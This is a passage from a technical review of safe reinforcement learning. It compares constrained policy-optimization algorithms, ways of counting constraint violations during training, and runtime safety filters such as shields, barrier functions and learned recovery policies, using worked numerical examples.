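For a small increase, this is roughly a² / (2m), so the same increase uses more of the trust region when the margin is small. Increases larger than the margin are forbidden.

In the two-parameter example with β = 1, a policy with a cost of 10 has a margin of 15. A C-TRPO update raises its cost by about 0.25, while a CPO update would raise it by 1.41 because the budget is still too far away to limit the step. At a cost of 24, C-TRPO's update raises the cost by only about 0.02 and puts almost all of the change into the harmless second parameter, so the policy can keep improving while it approaches the budget slowly.

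Milosevic and colleagues prove that a safe policy stays safe throughout training, but only for a continuous-time version of the method. The proof also assumes exact gradients, an environment with a finite number of states, and a policy model flexible enough to represent every policy. Under these conditions, as the policy nears the budget, the barrier changes the policy's direction before it can exceed the budget.

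The practical algorithm takes steps of finite size and estimates the cost from samples, so it can exceed the cost budget. Milosevic and colleagues say they did not analyse how it behaves with limited data. When they added noise to its cost estimates on one task, total violations increased with the noise.

For single updates, they prove a bound like CPO's, but with 1 / (1 − γ) where CPO has 1 / (1 − γ)². The smaller factor comes from their units and doesn't make the guarantee stronger. They multiply total costs by 1 − γ, so the maximum is 1 instead of 100. On this scale, CPO's excess of 140 becomes 1.4, which is still more than the maximum. The barrier does tighten the bound somewhat, because it takes up part of δ and leaves less for the KL divergence.

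If the policy goes over budget, C-TRPO switches to reducing cost alone, like CPO. But it returns to improving reward only once the cost is some margin below the budget, which in the experiments meant below 80% of it. With a budget of 25, recovery would start above 25 and continue down to 20, which gives the next few updates some room for error.

### Penalties that need no separate recovery step

C-TRPO relies on expensive calculations that scale poorly to large networks, and its barrier is undefined for a policy over the budget. Milosevic and colleagues address both problems with Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO). It replaces the barrier with a penalty that starts before the policy reaches the budget:

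penalty = κ × max(0, a − min(m, wm))

The setting w is between 0 and 1, and κ is the strength of the penalty. With w = 0.2 and a margin of 1, an update can raise the predicted cost by 0.2 without a penalty. If it does, the next update has a margin of 0.8 and can add 0.16. The point where the penalty begins thus moves towards the budget as the policy's cost does, so the penalty doesn't permanently keep the policy away from the best safe solution.

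When the policy is over budget, m is negative and the formula penalizes any update that doesn't bring the predicted cost back to the budget. The penalty discourages violations but doesn't prevent them, and the result depends on κ, which the designer must choose or change on a schedule. C3PO also replaces the strict trust region with the clipping used in proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive for large changes in action probabilities. Its stated aim is "approximately satisfying constraints, at least at convergence".

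*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a similar idea. Its algorithm gives the policy a small bonus for staying under budget, which gradually turns into a penalty as the cost rises. The bonus stops growing once the cost is well below the budget, so that the agent doesn't become overcautious to earn a larger bonus.

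*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty with CPO's trust region. The algorithm, FCPO, lets an update exceed the budget but penalizes the excess heavily. When the current policy is within the budget, a large enough penalty gives the same solution as CPO. When the policy is over the budget, FCPO reduces cost much as CPO's recovery step does, but without switching to a different update rule.

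Sun and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of their method, violations never increase from one update to the next and a policy within the cost limit stays within it. The version they tested uses PPO-style clipping and estimates from samples. Its final policies had an average cost below the limit of 25 on six of eight simulated tasks, but averaged 29.8 and 31.4 on the two tasks where a robot moves to a series of goals. In a separate test, costs on these two tasks stayed over the limit at every penalty strength from 5 to 40, which suggests that errors in the estimates, rather than a weak penalty, caused the excess.

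FCPO's main advantage is that it doesn't need a safe starting policy. This is useful in a simulator, but on a live system, a run that begins above the cost limit has already violated the safe exploration requirement, no matter how reliably the algorithm then reduces the cost.

The table shows what idealized versions of these updates would do in the two-parameter example. C3PO uses w = 0.2, and the penalties are large.

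| Method | Predicted cost after an update from 24 | Gain in reward from that update | Predicted cost after an update from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 25.4 | 0.283 | 31.4 |
| CPO | 25 | 0.273 | 28 |
| PCPO | 25 | 0.241 | 25 |
| C-TRPO | 24.02 | 0.201 | 28 |
| C3PO | 24.2 | 0.219 | About 28 |
| FCPO | 25 | 0.273 | About 28 |

The differences in the first column matter when cost predictions have errors. If the true cost differs from the prediction by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a policy with a predicted cost of 25 has a 50% chance of being over budget. The chance is about 5% for C3PO's policy and 2.5% for C-TRPO's. Both methods gain less reward per update, and their safety advantage shrinks as later updates use up their margin below the budget.

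### When these methods fit

Per-update methods suit harms that grow with total cost, such as wear, energy use or light contact with padded obstacles. The operator must be able to tolerate some batches that exceed the budget, because every method above detects an excess only after the policy has acted.

Training also needs a safe first policy. An untrained robot may be safe because it barely moves, but in most live systems the first policy will have to come from an existing controller or a simulator. It should be a strictly safe baseline, meaning that its expected cost is below the budget by a margin. Without that margin, a wrong prediction in the first update could put the policy over budget.

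As with Lagrangian methods, the team can leave a margin for overshoot by training with a stricter budget. A simulator run with the same batch size and δ shows roughly how far the iterates overshoot. If the worst iterates exceed the budget by 4 and the system can tolerate 25, a training budget of about 20 would be a reasonable start. With such a margin, we would try C-TRPO or C3PO before CPO on a live system, since both are designed to approach the budget gradually.

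None of these methods is suitable when a single event would be a catastrophe. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and the cost is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. Even if no change of action could alter the risk by more than 0.001, CPO's bound with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 would allow the risk to exceed its limit by up to 1.4, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most one in a million would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

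The cost estimates also fail when catastrophes are rare. If they occur at a budgeted rate of 0.001 per episode, a batch of 50 episodes has a 95% chance of containing none. The update will then be much the same as if there were no constraint, and may make a catastrophe more likely. If the batch does contain one catastrophe, the measured cost jumps to 0.02, 20 times the budget, and the recovery step begins after the harm is done.

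## What experiments show about violations during training

CPO's theorem allows more excess cost than any policy could incur, so only experiments can show how often CPO exceeds the cost budget during training. The two best-known experiments compared CPO with Lagrangian methods and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers also count violations in different ways, and the choice of measure can change which method looks safer.

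### Four ways to count violations

- The final cost is the expected cost of the last policy, J_C(π_N).
- The cost rate is the total cost of the whole training run divided by its total number of steps.
- The cost regret is the constraint violation regret from the first section, which adds up only the excess over the budget.
- The expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) describes how long the agent stays in an unsafe condition.

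The first is the usual measure, but it doesn't cover training. Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate. If every episode has T steps, the average training episode is within the budget d when the cost rate is at most d/T. For 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, this limit is 0.025. Milosevic and colleagues used the cost regret in their C-TRPO experiments.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) introduced EMCC in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. The calculation has three steps:

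1. In each episode of a batch, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
2. Keep the largest of these values in the batch.
3. Average the results over all batches.

Three invented training runs show how much the measures can differ. Each run has 100 iterates, with ten episodes per iterate and 1,000 steps per episode. The budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode.

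- In the steady run, every episode has 25 unsafe steps, all in one block.
- In the early-mistakes run, episodes have 105 unsafe steps under the first 20 iterates and five under the other 80. No two unsafe steps are next to each other.
- In the late-failure run, episodes have five unsafe steps under the first 99 iterates and 60 under the last one, always in one block.

| Run | Final cost | Cost rate | Cost regret | EMCC |
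|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Early mistakes | 5 | 0.025 | 1,600 | 0.001 |
| Late failure | 60 | 0.0056 | 35 | 0.0056 |

The early-mistakes run has the best final cost and the best EMCC, although its first 20 iterates had costs more than four times the budget. The late-failure run has the best cost rate but ends with an unsafe policy. The steady run has no cost regret but contains 25,000 unsafe steps, compared with 5,550 in the late-failure run.

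Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate to regret. They argued that equal total costs usually mean equal risk, so a measure should count every unsafe step. They conceded that the cost rate doesn't distinguish a steady run from one that swings widely around the same average.

Cost rate and EMCC also diverge in real experiments. Eckel and colleagues built a small task in which an agent must go around a forbidden region to approach a target. On the hardest version, CPO and an algorithm that limits conditional value at risk had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the last third of training, EMCC averaged over the worst 10% of batches was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for the other algorithm. EMCC was also misleading on this task. A Lagrangian method had the lowest value, 0.19, because it had settled on a short path straight through the forbidden region. Its final policy had a cost of 9 against a limit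 of 5.

Cost per episode can also mislead if episodes end early. When Eckel and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper, the Lagrangian method had a lower cost per episode than a competing algorithm in the first third of training, but its episodes were also much shorter. The Lagrangian method was less safe by EMCC, which divides by episode length.

A single catastrophe would hardly change any of these measures. One catastrophic step in a million adds 0.000001 to the cost rate if it counts as an ordinary unsafe step, so teams should count catastrophes separately.

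### The early studies disagree

The results from 2017 to 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, but they explain why CPO has such a mixed reputation. Achiam and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks. One was running in a circle, and the other was collecting apples while avoiding bombs. They used up to three robot bodies per task and did five or ten runs for each combination of task and body. They compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of trust-region updates.

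CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly to it in the simpler ones. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often broke it during training, most clearly with a four-legged robot in the circle task. The robot's cost stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Staying within the limit then required a higher weight on cost, but the algorithm raised the weight too slowly and the cost spiked.

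Achiam and colleagues tried a high starting weight of 1,000 with the simplest robot. The policy satisfied the constraint but could lose a lot of reward. They also doubted that a high starting weight would work in general, because the weight could fall while the agent was satisfying the constraint and then be too low when the agent learned something new.

Most of the paper's cost curves show the true cost combined with warnings from the failure predictor, because the algorithms were constraining that combined cost. In a separate test that measured the true cost alone, CPO nearly satisfied the constraint even without the predictor.

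Ray and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in Safety Gym. They trained three policies with each algorithm on each of the 18 constrained tasks, which combine three robots, three jobs and two densities of hazards. The table shows averages over all the tasks, relative to PPO, an ordinary algorithm that ignores the constraints.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over budget | Cost rate over training |
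|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO's cost rate was about two and a half times that of either Lagrangian method. CPO also finished training well over the cost limit, while the Lagrangian methods finished close to it. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their tasks were harder than the ones Achiam and colleagues had used.

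The Lagrangian methods gave up a lot of reward, and sometimes all of it. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054, so some of their safety came from robots that never learned the task. The relative cost figures also don't show whether a run stayed within its limit. A cost rate 0.245 times that of unconstrained PPO would be within the limit of 0.025 if PPO's rate were 0.08 (giving about 0.020), but almost twice the limit if PPO's rate were 0.2 (giving 0.049).

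Ray and colleagues may have hurt CPO's results by omitting the failure predictor and tuning each class of algorithm by hand. They warned that the results didn't represent the best each class could do. The missing predictor probably explains only part of the reversal, because CPO did well without it in the earlier test.

Eckel and colleagues (2024) then got results closer to the original ones. They used three tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with three runs per task.

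| Task | Cost rate, CPO | Cost rate, TRPO-Lagrangian | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling in a safe area | 0.05 | 0.17 | 13.2 | 74.7 |
| Moving to a series of goals | 0.01 | 0.05 | 42.6 | 27.1 |
| Hopping under a speed limit | 0.12 | 0.17 | 18.7 | 15.1 |

CPO had the lower cost rate on all three tasks but the higher final cost on two. In the goal task, its training episodes averaged about ten unsafe steps, well within the budget of 25, while its final policies averaged 42.6. Eckel and colleagues measured the final cost over only ten episodes per policy, so a few bad episodes could explain much of the difference. Both algorithms ended with a negative reward on the goal task, so neither learned it.

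Some of the Lagrangian method's early violations may also be due to its initial penalty weight. Eckel and colleagues set this weight to 0.001, so the method started with almost no penalty.

### Cost regret on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues (2025) compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. In four of them, a simulated body earns reward for distance but incurs a cost for moving too fast. In the other four, a robot or car navigates around hazards or stays inside a safe area. They trained five policies per task with each algorithm for 10 million steps, with a cost budget of 25.

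The table gives the cost regret for six of the ten algorithms. One of them, P3O, uses the same kind of penalty as C3PO but applies it only when the predicted cost exceeds the budget.

| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | PCPO | P3O | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,324 | 2,774 | 1,417 | 251 | 11 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,142 | 2,547 | 2,094 | 81 | 228 | 105 |
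| Humanoid, speed limit | 117 | 1,110 | 914 | 56 | 0 | 186 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 3,568 | 6,076 | 3,650 | 1,423 | 14 | 1,056 |
| Race car, circling | 2,247 | 4,890 | 2,574 | 4,060 | 1,368 | 1,466 |
| Point robot, goals | 2,532 | 4,095 | 2,234 | 2,674 | 1,215 | 2,460 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 2,701 | 2,828 | 1,981 | 1,825 | 832 | 2,626 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 6,067 | 10,343 | 3,256 | 7,334 | 12,134 | 6,300 |

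These sums include each iterate once, no matter how many episodes it ran. If each iterate ran 20 episodes, CPO's regret of 2,532 in the goal task would mean about 50,600 unsafe steps beyond the budget.

CPO did better at safe exploration, with lower regret than TRPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks, the opposite of what the Safety Gym ranking would suggest. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of CPO having lower regret on every task would be 1 in 256. TRPO-Lagrangian did better at safe convergence and would have ranked higher by final cost. It ended within the budget on seven tasks, while CPO did so on only three and exceeded the budget by less than 1 on two others.

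Some of the conflict with Safety Gym could come from the different measures used. Suppose one algorithm alternates between policies that cost 5 and 40, while another always produces policies that cost 28. The first has the lower average cost, 22.5, but its average excess over a budget of 25 is 7.5, compared with 3 for the second. The measures can't be the whole explanation, because Eckel and colleagues also used the cost rate and found CPO safer. CPO also ended far over budget in Safety Gym, whereas its final cost in their experiments was never above 33.5. The tasks, software and settings all differ, and any of these could have changed how CPO behaved.

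C-TRPO had much lower regret than CPO on three of the four speed-limit tasks, including the half-cheetah, where its regret was less than a tenth of CPO's. In the tasks with obstacles, its regret was only 3% lower than CPO's for goal and box-pushing, and 4% higher for the button task. It also ended over budget on these three tasks, with costs of 29.6, 27.1 and 36.8. Milosevic and colleagues describe C-TRPO as safe at the last iterate, which is true of their average over tasks but not of every task.

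The experiments also tested CPO with C-TRPO's longer recovery phase, to check whether the improvement came only from that phase. C-TRPO without the longer phase still had lower regret than CPO with it, so the barrier seems to help, at least on average over these tasks.

But the type of update did not reliably predict regret. PID Lagrangian, which has no guarantees for intermediate policies, had lower regret than both CPO and C-TRPO on the same three obstacle tasks. In the button task, its regret was about half of theirs. CUP, which projects its updates back towards the budget much as PCPO does, had the highest regret of all ten algorithms in both the goal task (11,716) and the button task (23,726).

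### The spread of episode costs

Regret uses the average cost of each policy, so it can't show how bad individual episodes were. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, presents the costs of all episodes during training. It covers four tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward of the algorithms in the first comparison, but their costs fluctuated widely, especially PPO-Lagrangian's. P3O and PCPO earned less reward but stayed within the limit more often. PID control considerably reduced the most extreme costs of the Lagrangian method. These results agree fairly well with the regret figures, except for CUP, whose costs OmniSafe describes as mostly below the limit. The two comparisons may have used different tasks and settings.

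The *Case Study* also leaves out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This makes the plots easier to read, but it can remove the episodes with the worst violations. The crashing policy from the section on constraints has rare accidents with a cost of 2,500 each, a mean cost of 25 and a standard deviation of about 249. The filter would remove everything above roughly 771, including every accident, so the policy would look perfectly safe.

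### Does safety during training cost reward?

On the speed-limit tasks, agents mostly didn't have to give up reward to stay safe while learning, contrary to a common belief. P3O had almost no regret with the ant, the humanoid and the hopper, and its final reward was within about 7% of the best among the ten algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian had a regret of 2,774 with the ant and earned slightly less reward than P3O (3,002 against 3,123).

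P3O did much worse on the navigation tasks. In the race car task, it earned a reward of 0.9, while C-TRPO earned 30.3 with only 7% more regret, so low regret and high reward were compatible here too. Milosevic and colleagues attribute P3O's low rewards to the wide margin it keeps below the budget. Its final cost in this task was 13.1, compared with C-TRPO's 21.7.

In the goal task, P3O had half the regret of C-TRPO but earned a reward of only 5.7, compared with C-TRPO's 20.9. None of the ten algorithms combined regret as low as P3O's with a high reward. In the button task, only TRPO-Lagrangian and PID Lagrangian ended within the budget, and neither earned a positive reward.

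The starting policy probably explains much of this pattern. An untrained agent can't run fast enough to break a speed limit, so it can learn to walk first and deal with the limit later. P3O's regret of zero with the humanoid means that even its first policy was within budget. A robot among hazards may hit them from its first episode, and every algorithm had a regret of at least 832 on all four navigation tasks. If this explanation is right, starting with a safe policy could prevent more violations than changing the algorithm.

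An algorithm's caution also affects its reward. When Milosevic and colleagues varied the strength of C-TRPO's barrier in the ant task, the reward began to fall only once the strength passed 1. In the same task, PCPO had about the same regret as C-TRPO but earned only 55% as much reward.

In their work on C3PO, Milosevic and colleagues make the stronger claim that staying within budget from early in training "seems to have a positive effect on final reward". This is plausible because an agent that reaches the budget limit too soon might get stuck with a mediocre policy there, while one that approaches it slowly has time to find a better one.

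However, their evidence is thin. It consists mainly of training curves, some of which they label as hand-picked, and the full results table gives reward and cost only at the end of training. C3PO's final cost was over the limit of 25 on two of the eight tasks, at 53.4 in the button task and 37.9 in the goal task. On both tasks, its reward was also clearly higher than C-TRPO's and CPO's, so the extra reward may have come from breaking the constraint.

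C3PO stayed within the budget on the other six tasks, with a higher reward than C-TRPO on three of them and a lower reward on the rest. On the half-cheetah task, PPO-Lagrangian reached a higher reward than C3PO (3,033 versus 2,458), with a final cost of 23.2. The results support the weaker conclusion that safety during training doesn't always reduce the final reward. Testing whether it increases the reward would require varying early violations while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed.

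### Measuring violations before choosing

These experiments show that a guarantee about each update doesn't predict fewer violations on a particular system, though it is still a reason to try a method. The same algorithm can also give different results in different experiments. In the goal task, C-TRPO's final cost was 29.6 (over budget) in the paper that introduced it and 23.3 (under budget) in the C3PO paper, although both used the same benchmark, budget, number of steps and number of runs.

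A team with a reasonable simulator can compare the candidate methods there before any of them learns on the live system. The test should use the intended initial policy, batch size and budget, because all three affect how many violations occur. Ray and colleagues insist that costs be measured during training episodes, since separate test episodes leave out the exploratory actions that would occur on the live system. The team should record every episode's cost, including outliers, so that it can calculate all four measures and examine the worst episodes.

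The average over several runs is less useful for this decision than it is in a research paper, because live training usually happens once. With the hopper, C-TRPO's average regret was 1,056, but the confidence interval ran from about 250 to 2,070. Suppose a team makes n simulated runs and the live run behaves like another draw from the same distribution. The chance that the live run is worse than all the simulated ones is then

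1 / (n + 1)

With three training runs, as in Safety Gym, the chance that the next run will have more violations than any of them is 25%. The chance is about 17% with five runs and 5% with 19. It will be higher on the real system if the simulator leaves out something that causes violations.

If a PID Lagrangian method has fewer and milder violations than CPO in such a test, and still learns the task, we would choose it for the live run despite its weaker theory. This comparison makes sense only if the operator can tolerate some instances of the harm, because every algorithm in these experiments exceeded its budget on at least some tasks.

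## Methods for systems where no violation is acceptable

Every algorithm in those experiments learned what was dangerous at least partly by doing it, which is no use against a catastrophe.

When an agent must respect a limit at every step but knows no safe actions in advance, no algorithm can guarantee zero violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm's total violation grows at least in proportion to √(HK), where H is the number of steps per episode and K is the number of episodes. Their algorithm matches this growth in K by trying risky-looking actions early so that it can avoid them for the rest of the run. This makes sense for a robot that can tolerate minor collisions, but it would be dangerous near people.

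The agent therefore needs some knowledge before it starts. Methods for preventing every violation differ mainly in what that knowledge is.

| What the designer has before training | How the method uses it |
|---|---|
| A policy with an expected cost below the budget | Runs that policy until the data support another one |
| A model of the system and a list of harmful states | Works out which actions could lead to harm and blocks them |
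| Examples of failures, or a safe backup policy | Estimates the risk of each action and takes over when it is too high |
| A limit on how wrong a learned model can be | Adds extra cost wherever the model is uncertain |
| An accurate simulator, but no list of harmful states | Allows an action only if the simulator finds a way back |
| A person who can recognize the danger in time | Lets the person block the action |

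### Starting from a strictly safe baseline

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show what a strictly safe baseline makes possible. Their algorithm handles problems with a finite table of states and actions. Before each episode, it goes through four steps:

1. It uses all earlier episodes to estimate the reward, the cost and the next-state probabilities for each action in each state.
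2. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward, which is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried.
3. It adds a similar surcharge to each estimated cost.
4. Among the policies whose total cost is within the budget even with the surcharges, it runs the one with the highest total reward, including the bonuses.

The agent tries unfamiliar actions because it is optimistic about their reward, but its pessimism about cost limits how often it can. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's estimated cost, and a policy's total cost, including these margins, must fit within the budget. At first the margins are so large that the algorithm runs only the baseline. If the baseline's cost is 10 and the budget is 25, the algorithm keeps running the baseline until its pessimistic estimate of that cost falls below 17.5, the midpoint between the two.

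With a probability the designer chooses, every policy in the run then stays within the budget. The reward regret (the total reward lost compared with always running the best safe policy) grows as Õ(√K) over K episodes, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. The main term in the regret is also inversely proportional to the baseline's margin, so halving the margin doubles that term.

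The surcharge on an action that the agent has taken n times is

(1 + H|S|) √(Z / n)

where |S| is the number of states and Z is a logarithmic term. To see how cautious this is, take an invented problem with 20 states, four actions and ten steps per episode. The budget is 2, the baseline costs 1, and the run will last a billion episodes with a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Even if the baseline follows the same route every time, the algorithm has to run it for about 580 million episodes before trying anything else. A real team would have to shrink the surcharge, and the theorem doesn't cover the smaller version.

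The guarantee is weaker if the designer knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its constraint cost is. For this case, Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm that keeps total violation below a constant however long training lasts. However, this bounds weak regret, so episodes under budget can cancel out episodes over it.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, extends this theory to agents with several kinds of reward. If the designer knows a safe baseline but not its cost, the algorithm can measure the cost by running the baseline, and every policy is still safe. If the designer knows neither, the algorithm must search for a safe policy during an estimation phase, when its policies may be unsafe. The bound allows the maximum possible violation in every episode of that phase. Unlike the 2021 bound, it applies to strong regret.

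### Zero violation with a random first episode

Zero budget violation in these theorems refers to expected cost, so the algorithms can still take unsafe actions. For example, before it has any data, the October 2026 algorithm chooses at random between the baseline and a policy that picks every action at random. It sets the odds so that the expected cost stays within the budget even if the random policy is unsafe at every step.

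Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, the budget is 25 and the baseline costs 10. The probability of choosing the random policy is then

(25 − 10) / (1,000 − 10) ≈ 1.5%

The paper suggests a cautious rule-based controller as a baseline for autonomous driving. With these numbers, the car would have a 1.5% chance of steering at random throughout its first episode, and this would satisfy the theorem's definition of zero violation.

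If the budget for catastrophes were zero, the baseline would have no margin and the theorems would not apply. A guarantee against catastrophes has to cover individual actions.

### Shields, barrier functions and reachable sets

A runtime filter can give such a guarantee if it has a correct model of the system. The filter has to keep the agent out of harmful states and out of what Xiong and colleagues call potentially unsafe states, from which no action is sure to avoid harm. The designer finds the potentially unsafe states by working backwards from the harmful ones, and the filter can then block every action that might lead to either kind of state.

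The calculation needs to know which next states are possible, but not how likely they are. A filter built this way is called a shield. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025), the 2018 paper that brought shields into reinforcement learning required them to be correct about what is safe and to interfere as little as possible.

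Suppose a cart is 8 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second. The agent chooses a new acceleration every half second. The designer believes the cart can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At speed v and braking rate b, the cart needs v² / (2b) metres to stop, which is 4 metres here, so it is safe for now.

The agent proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The filter checks the proposal as follows:

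1. It predicts that in half a second the cart will be 5.75 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second.
2. It calculates the stopping distance from there, which is 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres.
3. Since that is more than 5.75 metres, it replaces the action with the nearest safe one, an acceleration of 1.63.

The cart will then have exactly enough room to stop, so the filter will have to brake at full force in the next step. If the agent had proposed coasting, the filter would have allowed that action.

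A control barrier function makes the approach more gradual. It is a number h that is zero or more as long as the system is safe, and the filter limits how fast h can fall. For the cart, we can use the room left over after an emergency stop:

h = x − v² / (2b)

where x is the distance to the wall. For a system that acts in steps, a common rule is

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now)

With α = 1, this is the same filter as before. With α = 0.5, the spare room can fall from 4 metres to no less than 2, which allows the cart to coast but not accelerate. Full braking leaves h unchanged, so the filter always has at least one action it can accept. On a robot with many joints, the filter usually solves a small optimization problem at each step to find the acceptable action closest to the agent's proposal.

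Few systems have a formula as simple as the cart's. Reachability analysis finds the boundary numerically, by calculating all the states from which harm is unavoidable under the worst disturbance the designer allows for. The computation quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for the cart's position and speed has 10,000 points, but a grid for a system with six variables has a trillion. For a humanoid robot, with dozens of joints, researchers have to approximate the boundary or learn it from data.

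### When the brakes are weaker than the model

Suppose the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1.6 metres per second squared. The first filter still allows an acceleration of 1.63. Half a second later, the cart is 5.80 metres from the wall and needs 7.25 metres to stop. Even at full braking, it hits the wall at about 2.2 metres per second.

The barrier filter with α = 0.5 leaves more room, but it also fails if the agent keeps pushing towards the wall. After three steps, the cart needs 2.53 metres to stop but has only 2.52. In both cases, every action passed the check.

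The usual remedy is to plan for the worst braking the designer thinks possible. If the first filter assumes braking of 1.6, it allows an acceleration of only 0.70, and the highest speed it permits at each distance falls by about 11%. The guarantee then holds unless braking falls below 1.6, as it could on an icy floor.

A correct braking model doesn't help if the sensors are wrong. If the range sensor reads 8 metres when the wall is 7 metres away, the filter allows the same acceleration of 1.63 and the cart can't stop in time. The filter also has no information about a pallet left in front of the wall. A soft buffer on the wall and a mechanical speed limiter would fail for different reasons than the filter, so they are worth having as well.

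Real robots have such errors all the time. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tests a barrier filter on two robots without changing how their policies were trained. On a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints, a policy from a safe reinforcement learning method broke its constraints 10.04 times per second without the filter and 0.80 times per second with it. On a Kinova arm with seven joints, the filter eliminated violations. The results probably differ because the humanoid's balance and contact with the floor are hard to model.

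A 92% reduction is very useful if the violations only cause wear, and the filter also prevented shutdowns when the humanoid received aggressive speed commands. But 0.80 violations per second is still 48 per minute, so a barrier function's theoretical guarantee is not enough to rule out a catastrophe on a machine this complex.

### When no safe action is left

A filter also needs a rule for states in which harm is already unavoidable. If the cart is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, every action fails the check, but full braking with the original brakes would still halve the impact speed. A filter that passed on the agent's proposal instead could make the crash much worse.

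*FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm when no action meets its safety condition. In one test, a humanoid with 29 joints had to keep clear of a person, represented by boxes, while being pushed. It kept its balance after a light push, but after a strong one it let itself fall away from the person and protected its head and hands.

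In a walking task, the humanoid reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. The same policies ran on a real Unitree G1. If the safety rate refers to episodes, about five in every 10,000 would be unsafe, which is about 500 times the rate allowed by the exposure sum for a 10,000-episode run with a catastrophic harm.

### Learning when to intervene

If nobody can write down a model of the danger, a filter can learn to predict it. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains two policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy takes over whenever a separate network, the safety critic, estimates that the risk of a future violation is above a threshold.

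The critic and the recovery policy need examples of violations before training starts. For the navigation tasks and the physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. For a task where a robot pulls one block out from among others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good performance. Results were much worse without this preparation.

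The hardware experiment used a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms. Using overhead camera images, the robot had to learn to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three runs per algorithm, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method.

This measure doesn't show whether violations stop. An algorithm with 300 successes and 100 violations scores about the same as one with 30 and 10. In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to call a human supervisor instead. We would not use the method to prevent catastrophes on a live system unless a simulator could supply examples of them,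 because otherwise someone would have to cause a few first.

SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), starts from a backup policy, such as braking to a halt, that is known to be safe from the usual starting position. It compares the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy with the risk of following the backup policy immediately. If the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.

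This comparison has an advantage over a fixed limit on risk in states where even the backup policy is likely to fail. Under a fixed limit, the backup policy would keep taking control in those states, whereas SAILR lets the agent try something else.

If the risk estimates are correct, the filter adds at most η / (1 − γ) to the backup policy's own risk. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, it could raise the chance of an unsafe event by up to 10 percentage points. To keep the increase to one in a million, η would have to be one in 100 million. Errors in the estimates are also divided by 1 − γ, so they would have to be about that small too, and no learned network is likely to be that accurate.

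In simulation, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer unsafe episodes during training than CPO or a Lagrangian method, neither of which uses a filter. The tests used a robot that circles inside a safe area and a running half-cheetah.

### Learning a model cautiously

An agent can also learn a model of its environment and plan inside it, so that fewer of its mistakes happen in the real system. The danger is that the model is wrong about actions the agent has rarely tried. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a penalty to the predicted cost:

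predicted cost + κ × uncertainty

For problems with a finite number of states, a large enough penalty provably keeps every policy within the budget with high probability. But the penalty used in the proof is often so large that no policy satisfies the constraint.

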